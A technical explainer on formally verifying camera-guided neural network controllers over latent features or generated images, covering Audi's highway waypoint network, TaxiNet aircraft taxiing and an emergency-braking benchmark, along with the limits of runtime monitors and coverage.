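# Verifying learned systems over latent features instead of raw inputs

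## What is left out when a proof starts after the camera

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A proof over all speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, for example, includes the speeds nobody thought to test. Over the past decade, researchers have built tools that produce such proofs for neural networks, and they want to use them on the networks that steer cars, land aircraft and move robot arms.

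Neural networks that control vehicles mostly read camera images, but proofs that the whole vehicle stays safe usually start from a much smaller set of numbers, called latent features. These may be the values in a late layer of the network, an estimated position, or the few inputs from which a second network can generate an image. The learned component that computes latent features from an image is called an encoder. A proof over latent features can be correct and still leave open whether the vehicle is safe, because it doesn't cover some step between the road and the features.

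### From the road to the steering wheel and back

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe a camera-guided machine with four equations that repeat at every time step t:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ). The physical state s (where the car is, which way it points) and the surroundings e (light, weather, worn paint) together produce an observation o, such as an image.
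- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ). A network turns the image into a state estimate ŝ, for instance a distance in metres.
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ). A controller turns the estimate into a command.
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ). The physical system responds, and its new state determines the next image.

The last step feeds the first in a closed loop, so a perception error at one moment changes what the camera sees at the next. Inside h, an encoder usually reduces the image to features, and a few remaining layers turn the features into an estimate or directly into a command. The full chain runs from the world through the sensor, the encoder, the features and the controller to the physical system.

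Peper and colleagues treat π and f as known and g and h as black boxes. This is common, since engineers can write down how a car responds to its brakes but not how a wet road will look to a camera at dusk. Yet the safety property concerns the physical state. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) uses an aircraft-taxiing example throughout, in which the aircraft must never stray more than a fixed number of metres from the centreline. The network receives pixels rather than a measurement of that distance.

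### What a verifier computes

A neural-network verifier checks whether a property P of a network F holds for every input in a set X. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives this standard definition and adds that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in manageable time as networks grow.

Since X normally contains infinitely many points, the verifier pushes the whole set through the network at once and computes bounds on what each neuron can produce. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks each neuron separately uses only the fact that both copies lie between 0 and 1, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. This range is an over-approximation, a set certain to contain everything the network can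 produce and possibly more. If the over-approximation contains no dangerous output, the network cannot produce one from any input in X. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the verifier can split the input range and try again. In this example, splitting the input into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 narrows the computed output range to −0.5 to 0.5.

Practical tools are less crude because they track linear relations between neurons, but they combine bounding and splitting in the same way. A run can end in a proof, a counterexample (a specific input that breaks the property), or no verdict.

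A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true of the model it analysed, and complete if it can settle every case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats this as the most important way to classify verifiers from a safety perspective. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, searches for a network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls those verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that SobolBox received two penalties for wrong answers on a set of only 21 tasks.

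A soundness proof also covers only the model that was analysed. Verification usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that flip their classifications only in a particular deployment environment. Leaving out the camera creates the same kind of gap between the analysed model and the deployed system, but a far wider one.

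### Why not start at the pixels

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) named two obstacles and illustrated them with the requirement that the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right.

One obstacle to verifying over raw inputs is that many closed-loop methods divide the input space into small cells and analyse each one, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, compare two controllers for a taxiing aircraft. One reads only the sideways offset and the heading error, while the other reads the 128 pixels of an image shrunk to 8 by 16. With ten intervals per input, analysing the first controller takes 100 cells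 and analysing the second takes 10¹²⁸.

Tools that bound a network's output for a single query have since become much stronger. In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Size alone therefore no longer rules out a proof for a large image network. But on much smaller classifiers trained to be robust, the same verifier reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks.

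Each of the 18 properties in the VGGNet16 result concerns bounded changes to the pixels of one photograph. None concerns all photographs of a dog, because nobody can write down that set. Greater speed does not remove this other obstacle, specification, which is the harder of the two for the road-bends-right requirement. A verifier needs X as a formula. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, as *CAMUS* (2019) observes, but few grids make sense, and no one can describe which ones do. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, and finds each of these as hard to specify as the pedestrian.

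Two approaches keep the proof at the pixel level without defining which images a camera could produce, but both have limits. The first lets X be every possible image. Cheng and colleagues report that this always yields counterexamples, typically pictures without texture that no camera on a road would take, and that experts reject them. The second verifies a small region of slightly altered copies around each training image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most common approach, and as a stand-in for a set that lacks a precise mathematical definition. These regions cover sensor noise but not a change of lighting or a new skid mark, which alters thousands of pixels at once in a coordinated way.

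### Two places to cut the chain

Researchers therefore move the starting point, in one of two directions.

The first approach starts the proof at the features and leaves out the encoder. Every image produces some list of feature values, so if the remaining layers behave well for every possible list, they behave well for every image, however the encoder works. This reasoning is sound and needs no assumption about images, but the proof rarely succeeds because some possible feature values nearly always lead to a bad output. The prover therefore restricts the set of values, for example to the smallest box that contains the features of every training image. The proof then depends on the encoder mapping every image the car will meet into that box, but neither the encoder nor the camera has been verified.

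The features may also lack necessary information. An encoder can map many physical states to the same features, and nothing computed from those features can tell the states apart. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls such a group of states a fiber.

The second approach keeps the perception network in the proof and replaces the camera with a generator, a network trained to generate the image that belongs to a given physical state. The generator often takes a few extra latent variables for everything the state does not fix, such as lighting. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that no established method exists for modelling the range of real images a system might encounter, so the generator serves as a substitute, called a perception surrogate. Joined end to end, the generator and perception network form one larger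 network whose input is a few numbers, which the verifier can handle.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, used a generator to verify a network that estimates a car's distance to a lane marking. The generator takes a distance and a yaw angle and draws a 16-by-16-pixel image of the line. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked whether, in each cell, the estimate always stays within 0.25 m of the distance used to draw the image. Each cell covers infinitely many images, and a counterexample is a distance and an angle, which an engineer can read. The 2026 competition included a related set of 21 tasks, in which a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The joined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The two best tools settled 20 of the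 tasks, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

The proof does not verify the camera or the scene in front of it. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge this by defining correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is their generator. If the generator never draws a line half hidden by leaves, the proof does not cover that case. Coverage is the share of the real sensor's possible outputs that lies inside the set the proof considered. Because the generator learned from a finite sample, the proof does not guarantee coverage, which has to be measured.

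### A car that brakes at 25 metres

A small calculation makes the division of labour concrete. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². To stop, it needs

v² / 2a = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m.

The car's controller brakes fully when the estimated distance reaches 25 m. With a perfect estimate and no delays, the car stops 2.5 m short of the obstacle. If the estimate is 2 m too high, the car starts braking at a true distance of 23 m and stops only 0.5 m short. An overestimate of 2.5 m leaves no margin, and anything larger causes a collision. Underestimates only make the car brake early.

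The resulting theorem guarantees that the car does not run into the obstacle as long as the camera network never overestimates the distance by more than 2.5 m. Its derivation does not involve images, so the theorem would still hold if the camera network were replaced with a much worse one. But its condition would then be false, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the car avoids the obstacle.

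This argument uses assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves what each component guarantees under stated assumptions about the others, then chains the results together. Mitra and colleagues split the work for camera-guided systems into correctness and conformance. Correctness means that the loop is safe if perception keeps within certain limits, which for a state estimate can take the form of a perception contract. Conformance means that perception does keep within them. The braking calculation proves correctness, but it does not prove the conformance claim that the camera network stays within 2.5 m.

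Testing can partly support that claim. Suppose 10,000 independently chosen images show no overestimate above 2.5 m. Then, at 95% confidence, the true rate of such errors is below about 3 in 10,000 for images drawn in the same way as the sample. But a camera taking 30 frames a second produces 10,000 images in under six minutes. With an image generator, a verifier might instead prove that the network stays within 2.5 m on every image the generator can produce for distances between 20 and 30 m. This would be a gain because the proof would cover the camera network, but it would replace one condition with another, that the camera delivers only images the generator could have produced.

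The proof also depends on assumptions about braking and delay. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 28 m to stop and hits the obstacle even with a perfect estimate from perception. A delay of a tenth of a second uses up 1.5 m of the 2.5 m margin. Unlike the assumption about perception, these are easy to write down and to measure with a tape and a stopwatch.

### Three questions for any such proof

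Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee proved for a model carries over to the deployed system when a true assumption links the two. Without that assumption, the proof applies only to the model. They reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, and labelled the 423 assumptions they found. Of the labels, 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, while 53.8% concerned how a paper models its system. They conclude that papers often leave the link between reliable perception and safety implicit, even where the safety claim depends on it. Readers often have to reconstruct that link themselves.

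The proof for the braking car covers every run at 15 m/s or less, with braking of at least 5 m/s² and an overestimate of at most 2.5 m. A proof over features may cover a box in a space whose axes have no names, which makes it much harder to say what has been left out.

The link between that set and real inputs may be a bound computed from the network itself, a dataset, a statistical estimate, or somebody's judgement that the simulator looks right. Mitra and colleagues warn that when the link comes from data, the assurance is valid only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain, the range of roads, weather, light and speeds its makers intend it for.

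The proof guarantees nothing outside the set, so safety there depends on whatever else the designers built. Some designers add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that the proof's assumption still holds. This works when the assumption concerns something the machine can observe, such as whether the current features lie inside the box. The 2.5 m bound can't be checked this way, because that would require the true distance, which the car uses the camera network to estimate. If the network estimates 40 m when the obstacle is 24 m away, the theorem's condition has failed, and the theorem gives the car no way to detect this.

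## Audi's highway network: a proof that starts at a hidden layer

A conventional self-driving system detects objects and lane markings first and plans a path from them. Audi developed a network that skips those steps and takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint, the spot the car should head for, and the orientation it should have there. The network is a hot standby, a second system that runs alongside the main one and can take over from it. Using images from one stretch of the A9, a German motorway, Cheng and colleagues tried to prove that the network never outputs a waypoint far to the left when the road bends right.

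The proof began at a layer close to the output and left out all earlier layers, which made the problem small enough for an exact solver. The specification problem remained, because "the road bends right" is no easier to write as a formula over unlabelled neuron values than over pixels.

### A classifier in place of a definition

Cheng and colleagues use examples to define what counts as a road bending right. People label each training image by whether the road bends right. A small extra network, the input property characterizer, learns to reproduce those labels from the values in the chosen hidden layer. It must classify every training image correctly.

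Write f(x) for the hidden-layer values that an image x produces, h for the characterizer and g for the remaining layers of the steering network, so that the car receives g(f(x)). Linear inequalities define the forbidden outputs, for example all waypoints more than some distance to the left. The solver then looks for a list of hidden-layer values n such that

h(n) = 1 (right bend) and g(n) is a forbidden output.

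If no such list exists, no image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend can make the network steer far left.

The solver can give an exact answer because each late layer either contains ReLU neurons or applies batch normalization. A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Batch normalization, after training, only shifts and scales each value by constants. Mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimization method, represents each ReLU with one on-off variable and everything else with linear equations. Any looseness in the proof therefore comes from the set of lists n that the solver has to search.

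### Which hidden-layer values to search

Cheng and colleagues' first lemma covers the simplest choice, which is to search every list of real numbers. If no list both makes the characterizer report a right bend and leads to a forbidden output, the network is safe on right bends whatever the earlier layers compute, provided the characterizer recognises right bends correctly.

The search usually fails because it includes lists in which a neuron has the value one million, but h and g were trained only on values that real images produce. Far from those values, h can output "right bend" while g outputs "far left".

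The second lemma allows a smaller set S, as long as S contains f(x) for every possible image x. A verifier can compute S from the full range of pixel values, but the resulting bounds can be very loose, and S must still include the features of pure noise.

If S is too coarse, Cheng and colleagues instead use the range of values each neuron took across the training images. Neither lemma covers this step, because a neuron that stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training may take the value 0.7 on a new image. The proof then holds only while every neuron stays within its recorded range, so a runtime monitor has to check this as the car drives, which takes two comparisons per neuron.

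Setting a separate range for each neuron still allows many combinations of values that never occurred in the training data. Suppose three training images give two neighbouring neurons the values (0, 0.1), (0.3, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.6). The ranges are 0 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.6, so the solver must also consider (0.6, 0.1), which resembles none of the three. If a later neuron subtracts the second value from the first, its computed output runs from −0.6 to 0.5. In all three images, the second value exceeds the first by between 0 and 0.1. Adding that as a constraint narrows the output to between −0.1 and 0.

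Cheng and colleagues found that ranges alone were often not enough for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of adjacent neurons. This adds four differences for a layer of five neurons, whereas recording every pair would add ten. They chose adjacent neurons because common software can compute all those differences in one instruction. However, the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so two neurons whose values rise and fall together may be far apart in that order, and the recorded differences then constrain them only loosely.

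### What the solver could and could not exclude

Cheng and colleagues used the set built from training data to prove conditionally that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on in that situation. That mistake is more likely on a motorway bend and would also take a car out of its lane.

The researchers suspect that the failed proof is mainly due to a limitation of the network itself. The failure doesn't settle this, because the solver's counterexample is a list of neuron values that may not correspond to any image. The paper also gives no error rate for the characterizer and no false-alarm rate for the monitor, so readers can't judge how often the conditions of the successful proof hold.

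For some other properties, verification never reached the solver. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characterizer for traffic in adjacent lanes, but its performance was close to chance. Without a working characterizer, they could not state a requirement about that traffic at this layer, let alone prove it.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large input to a small output discards information the output does not need. If the waypoint does not depend on the neighbouring lane, the late layers need not retain information about it. The researchers expect a counterexample to exist in that case, and suggest looking for one by collecting more data or deliberately altering images.

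The theory is disputed for networks of this kind. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews experiments in which the predicted compression appeared with neurons whose output levels off at both ends, but not in ReLU layers. The information about adjacent lanes may therefore have survived in a form that the characterizer could not detect. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how to test for this. Some prefer very simple classifiers, so that any success is due to the layer and not the classifier, while others want the most powerful classifier possible, because a weak one underestimates what the layer contains.

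Attaching the characterizer to an earlier layer might help, but the solver would then have to handle more layers and usually more neurons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, a small language model. A linear classifier was best at telling true statements from false ones when it read the middle layers. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable.

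Newer driving networks increasingly keep separate internal representations of surrounding road users, the car itself and the road geometry, according to *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). A characterizer for adjacent traffic would probably work better on these representations, but a proof would have to include all the planning layers that follow.

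### When the characterizer misses a bend

Both lemmas assume what Cheng and colleagues call perfect generalization, meaning that a characterizer that is right on all training images is also right on every other image. No finite set of labelled images can establish this. The assumption is certainly false if two images produce the same hidden-layer values but the road bends right in only one, because the characterizer must give both images the same answer and so is wrong about one of them.

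A more serious weakness is that the characterizer and the steering layers use the same features. Suppose a line of fresh tar causes the early layers to compute the features of a left bend when the road bends right. The characterizer outputs "no right bend", and the steering layers output a waypoint to the left, which is the failure the proof was meant to rule out. The proof is still correct, because it covers only features that the characterizer classifies as a right bend. The monitor raises no alarm either, because the features of a left bend are ordinary.

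Cheng and colleagues account for misses with a probability γ, the share of all images in which the road bends right but the characterizer outputs "no". Take 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show a right bend:

| Characterizer's output | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Right bend | 970 | 50 |
| No right bend | 30 (γ = 0.3%) | 8,950 |

The 50 false positives are harmless because the proof covers them too, but it doesn't cover the 30 misses. Cheng and colleagues therefore weaken the claim to a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, here 99.7%, provided that the network's output is safe on any training images the characterizer missed.

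That figure makes the result look better than it is because γ is a share of all images. The characterizer misses 3% of right bends. On a straighter motorway, where only 1% of images show a right bend, a characterizer that always outputs "no" would have a γ of 1%. The solver would find no list of values classified as a right bend and finish immediately, and the guarantee would be 99% even though nothing had been proved about right bends. Dividing γ by the share of images that show a right bend avoids this problem because it gives the miss rate among right bends.

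The true value of γ is also unknown. If 30 of 10,000 labelled images are misses, γ is below about 0.41% at 95% confidence, but only if the images are independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Consecutive video frames are not independent, and one stretch of the A9 does not represent every motorway. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) warned that test data for autonomous driving will very likely deviate from the real world, which makes any probabilistic claim hard to certify.

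Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues later argued, in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems. Instead of absolute proof, they say, researchers should aim for an error rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. In the example above, ε would be 0.41% and δ would be 5%. They propose deriving these numbers for a network running together with a monitor, but leave combining the separate estimates to future work.

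Later attempts to read features from hidden layers suggest that these readings often miss a feature that is present. One method trains a decision tree on neuron values and extracts rules of the form "if these neurons lie in these ranges, the image contains a pedestrian". *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) replicates the method and compares the results with those of the original tests. In the original test on an object detector for driving, the best rule for pedestrians recognised only 35% of the test images that contained one. A proof that used this rule to define "pedestrian" would leave out the other 65%. In the replication, the rules were right more than 99% of the time when they applied, but on average they recognised only 60% of the relevant images of handwritten digits and 46% of those of lymphoma tissue.

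In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) joined up to ten rules with "or". The combined rules matched about 26 percentage points more of the relevant digit images and 31 points more of the tissue images, while precision fell by less than one point. A solver could check the combination one rule at a time.

Labelling images for every new property is slow, and a network's features may mix concepts so that no single direction corresponds to, say, wheels. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, therefore take the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. They fit a linear map with an offset from a classifier's hidden layer to CLIP's features, where the text "wheels" already has a direction. They can then check, for example, that whenever the classifier outputs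 "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. This removes the need to label images for each concept, but the proof depends on how well the map fits and on whether CLIP's direction for "wheels" matches what people mean by the word.

None of these methods addresses the tar line, because they all use the features of the network under test. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) instead define the property with a separate network that takes the image itself as input. They advise training it on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. The drawback is that the proof has to start at the pixels again. They tested the approach on traffic signs and handwritten digits, which are far smaller problems than a motorway scene.

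### What a monitor on neuron values catches

The Audi proof also depends on the monitor that compares hidden-layer values with their recorded ranges, and in practice such monitors raise false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) tested them on a laboratory race track with a network that, like Audi's, computed waypoints from images. The best ordinary monitor raised a warning on 0.62% of normal inputs. At 30 frames a second, that would be a false alarm about every five seconds.

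For each training image, Cheng computed all the neuron values that small disturbances could produce and widened the recorded ranges to include them. False alarms fell to 0.125%, or about one every 27 seconds at the same frame rate, while the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but rarely raised correct ones. Wider ranges make the proof harder because the solver has to search everything the monitor accepts.

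Using several small boxes avoids some of this conflict. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group similar training images and fit one box to each group, because a single box around all the data encloses too much empty space. They also found that the best layer depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. They measured how often an unfamiliar image receives a higher anomaly score than a familiar one; chance would give 50%. Adding earlier layers raised this rate from 92.5% to 95.5% for one classifier and images very unlike its training data, but lowered it from 79.6% to 76.2% for another classifier and images that resembled its training data.

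A more direct test of a monitor is whether it detects the network's errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put a box monitor on the last layer before the output of a network that locates runways in landing images. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 images. The monitor detected about a fifth of those errors. It also rejected some images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 6.6% of all images. Dario and colleagues also tested monitors that check the flight position or the raw image, and concluded that all of the monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

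The box monitor did worse on damaged images. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. A crude check of the raw image, based on properties such as brightness and edge count, rejected all of these images, including those the network got right. The noise had evidently left most late-layer values inside their usual ranges. A better-fitting box would catch more of these cases but not all, since researchers have proved that some failures escape every monitor placed after the encoder.

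## Aircraft taxiing and emergency braking: proofs over generated images

When a generator replaces the camera, the proof covers the whole perception network. It can therefore reveal an error in the early layers, which the Audi proof could not, as long as the generator can produce the image that causes the error.

### A taxiing aircraft and its two-number state

Katz and colleagues tried this approach on TaxiNet, a benchmark based on a Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Their aircraft is a Cessna 208B in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, rolling down a runway at 5 m/s. Two numbers describe its state. The crosstrack position p is the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway in degrees. A neural network estimates both from the view of a camera on the right wing, and a fixed rule turns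 the estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight down the runway therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. In a time step Δt, p changes by vΔt sin θ and θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels.

Katz and colleagues cropped each colour image, converted it to grey, shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifted its average brightness to 0.5 to produce the perception network's input. They collected 10,000 such images from the same 200 m of runway, at random positions up to 11 m from the centreline and random headings up to 30 degrees from it.

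They used these images to train a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator draws images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the state, so the generator learns what the runway looks like from a given p and θ. The generator also takes two latent variables, each between −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues intended them mainly for the position along the runway, which determines how much of a centreline dash is in view, but nothing in the training makes either variable represent that position.

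Most verifiers at the time needed simple layers with ReLU neurons, so the researchers first trained a convolutional generator and then trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They also tried training the small network directly as a GAN, but it appeared to draw only the stretches of runway between dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. A proof over that network could have been correct without covering any images that show the centreline dashes.

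### From 16,384 cells to a proof

The joined network takes p, θ and the two latent variables as inputs. Katz and colleagues divided each state variable into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 cells of about 0.17 m by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier computed, to within 0.0001, the smallest and largest steering angles over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables. The equations of motion turn these bounds into a range of next states, and every cell that the range touches counts as reachable.

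For a cell with heading errors between 0 and 0.47 degrees, the verifier might find steering angles between −2 and −1.5 degrees. The controller issues one command per second, and because v and L are both 5, a small steering angle turns the aircraft by about the same angle in that second. The next heading error would therefore lie between −2 and −1.03 degrees. This range overlaps three of the 128 heading intervals, and the next step of the analysis starts from all three in full.

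To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the researchers marked every cell more than 10 m from the centreline as a failure. They then marked every cell from which a marked cell is reachable, and repeated this until there were no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway for as long as it taxis. The proof covers every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. A rerun in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* verified 90% of the state space.

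Katz and colleagues also started the analysis from all positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, and followed the set of reachable cells forward. The set shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. In the rerun, which handled the motion slightly differently, the set reached a similar region after 20 seconds.

### Which images the taxiing proof covers

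The first verification results showed that the generator often drew images with artifacts when a latent variable was close to the end of its range. Katz and colleagues therefore cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent values. The cut is reasonable because a steering error on an image that no camera would take does not count against the controller. But a smaller range can only make the proof easier, and the researchers chose it after looking at the results, so someone has to check that the cut has not also removed realistic images.

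Recall, the measure used to check the generator, is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of some generated image. For each training image, an optimiser searches for the most similar image that the generator can draw for the same state and computes the distance between the two. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing a single pixel from white to black. The cut to ±0.8 did not significantly lower recall, and the generator with mode collapse scored worse, as expected. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line, at a state near the limit of the range.

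Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't extend the proof to real images. Katz and colleagues do not set a distance at which a generator is good enough, and no distance above zero would guarantee that the proof holds for real images, because the perception network may respond differently to a real image than to its nearest generated neighbour. They suggest adding pixel noise around each generated image to cover nearby real ones, but leave this to future work. They also measure recall on the generator's training images. High recall on 200 m of one runway is no evidence about rain, dusk or another airport. Other researchers have analysed the same task using estimated probabilities of perception errors instead of a generator.

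### Why a faster controller is harder to verify

The taxiing controller steers only once a second. Control engineers expect a faster controller to perform better, but it is harder to verify. In the rerun, the verified share of the state space was 90% at one command per second, 89% at two, 76% at ten and zero at a hundred. The analysis rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every command, so more commands mean more rounding.

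In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) address this rounding and a related loss of precision within each step. The original method computes one steering range for a whole cell and combines the extremes, so it may pair a state at the left of the cell with a command that occurs only at the right. Cai and colleagues analyse the motion together with the networks, which preserves the connection between each state and its command. They also use unrolling, which chains several copies of the generator, controller and motion into one larger network. With two copies, rounding adds error only every second step.

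On the taxiing task, analysing two steps at a time instead of one shrank the region in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240, but increased the computation from 51 machine-hours to 3,955.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, who carried out the rerun, instead modelled a controller that acts continuously. They replaced the network in each region with a straight-line approximation plus an error margin, and reported 84% of the state space as safe. That figure is guaranteed only if the network stays within the margins. When they tried to confirm this with verifiers, the tools returned no answer for about 80% of the cells.

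### An emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder task, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance, from 0 to 60 m, and the speed, from 0 to 30 m/s. A network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image made with the driving simulator CARLA, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command, 20 times a second. The image generator takes the distance and four latent variables as input. A grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, covers the state space.

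Without unrolling, the method could not prove any cell safe, even the one where the car is furthest from the obstacle and almost stationary. In that cell the car moves at most 0.3 m/s, or 1.5 cm between commands. If it starts at the edge nearest the obstacle, one step takes it into the next cell, and the analysis then includes every position in that cell, up to 0.6 m further on. After 99 such steps, or about five seconds, the analysis has the car travelling 60 m and hitting the obstacle. Braking does not prevent this, because a single step may reduce the speed by less than 0.3 m/s and leave the car in the same speed interval.

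Unrolling two steps verified 384 of the 10,000 cells, and three steps verified 2,669. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463. That left 3,868 cells, nearly 39%, unresolved, and unrolling more steps took too much computation. Slowing the controller to 5 commands a second reduced the unresolved share to 3.5%, but simulations of the slower controller found crashes in 4.4% more cells. The number of verified cells is therefore a poor guide to which of two controllers is safer.

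Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells with the same generator and the original 20 commands a second. Their procedure applies several methods in turn:

- Falsification simulates thousands of starting states and latent values in each cell. This found a crash in 3,464 cells.
- Forward analysis bounds the reachable states step by step until the car has certainly stopped, which verified 2,208 cells. Tighter bounds and splitting cells into smaller ones added 551.
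- Unrolling, the technique that Cai and colleagues rely on, added only 3. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet found out why.
- Backward analysis starts from the obstacle and works out which states could still lead to a crash. If the forward bound at some intermediate moment contains none of them, the cell is safe. This verified the remaining 3,774.

The whole run took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. The bounding software uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers do not claim that its bounds are sound against its own rounding errors.

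A falsified cell contains at least one starting state that leads to a crash, but the crash is often unavoidable. With full braking, the modelled car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and 57 m from 30 m/s. In nearly a third of the state space, the car is too fast and too close for any controller to stop it in time. Most of the 3,464 falsified cells are of this kind and would remain falsified even with a perfect camera.

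### A complete proof over poor images

Resolving every cell shows how the system behaves when the generator replaces the camera. To measure how closely the generator matches the camera, Akinwande and colleagues compared its output with simulated camera frames using structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. The GAN scored 0.449. It reproduced the average brightness but lost most of the scene's structure.

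The researchers also trained their own generators, which they call world models, for the grey and colour versions of the task. These scored much higher with far fewer parameters.

| Generator and verification method | Structural similarity | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, three-step unrolling | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, combined procedure | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
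| Grey world model | 0.713 | no run reported | – | – | – |
| Colour GAN, combined procedure | 0.489 | out of memory | – | – | – |
| Colour world model, combined procedure | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

So the only fully resolved system is the one with the least faithful images. The comparison somewhat favours the world models, because Akinwande and colleagues trained them on frames from the same simulated drives as the test frames. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training images, which may have looked different. On the taxiing task, where both kinds of generator were trained on the same images, the gap is much smaller, with 0.849 for the GAN that Katz and colleagues verified and 0.904 for the best world model.

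The GAN proof also covers very little variation. Cai and colleagues list a standard normal distribution for the generator's four latent variables, so values around 1 or −1 are common, but the proof only allows each variable to range from −0.01 to 0.01. Four random draws would all land in that range about four times in a billion. The complete result therefore probably covers little more than one typical image for each distance. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that wider latent ranges will need more scalable methods. By comparison, the taxiing proof covers 64% of the latent values used in training, despite the doubts about its cut to ±0.8.

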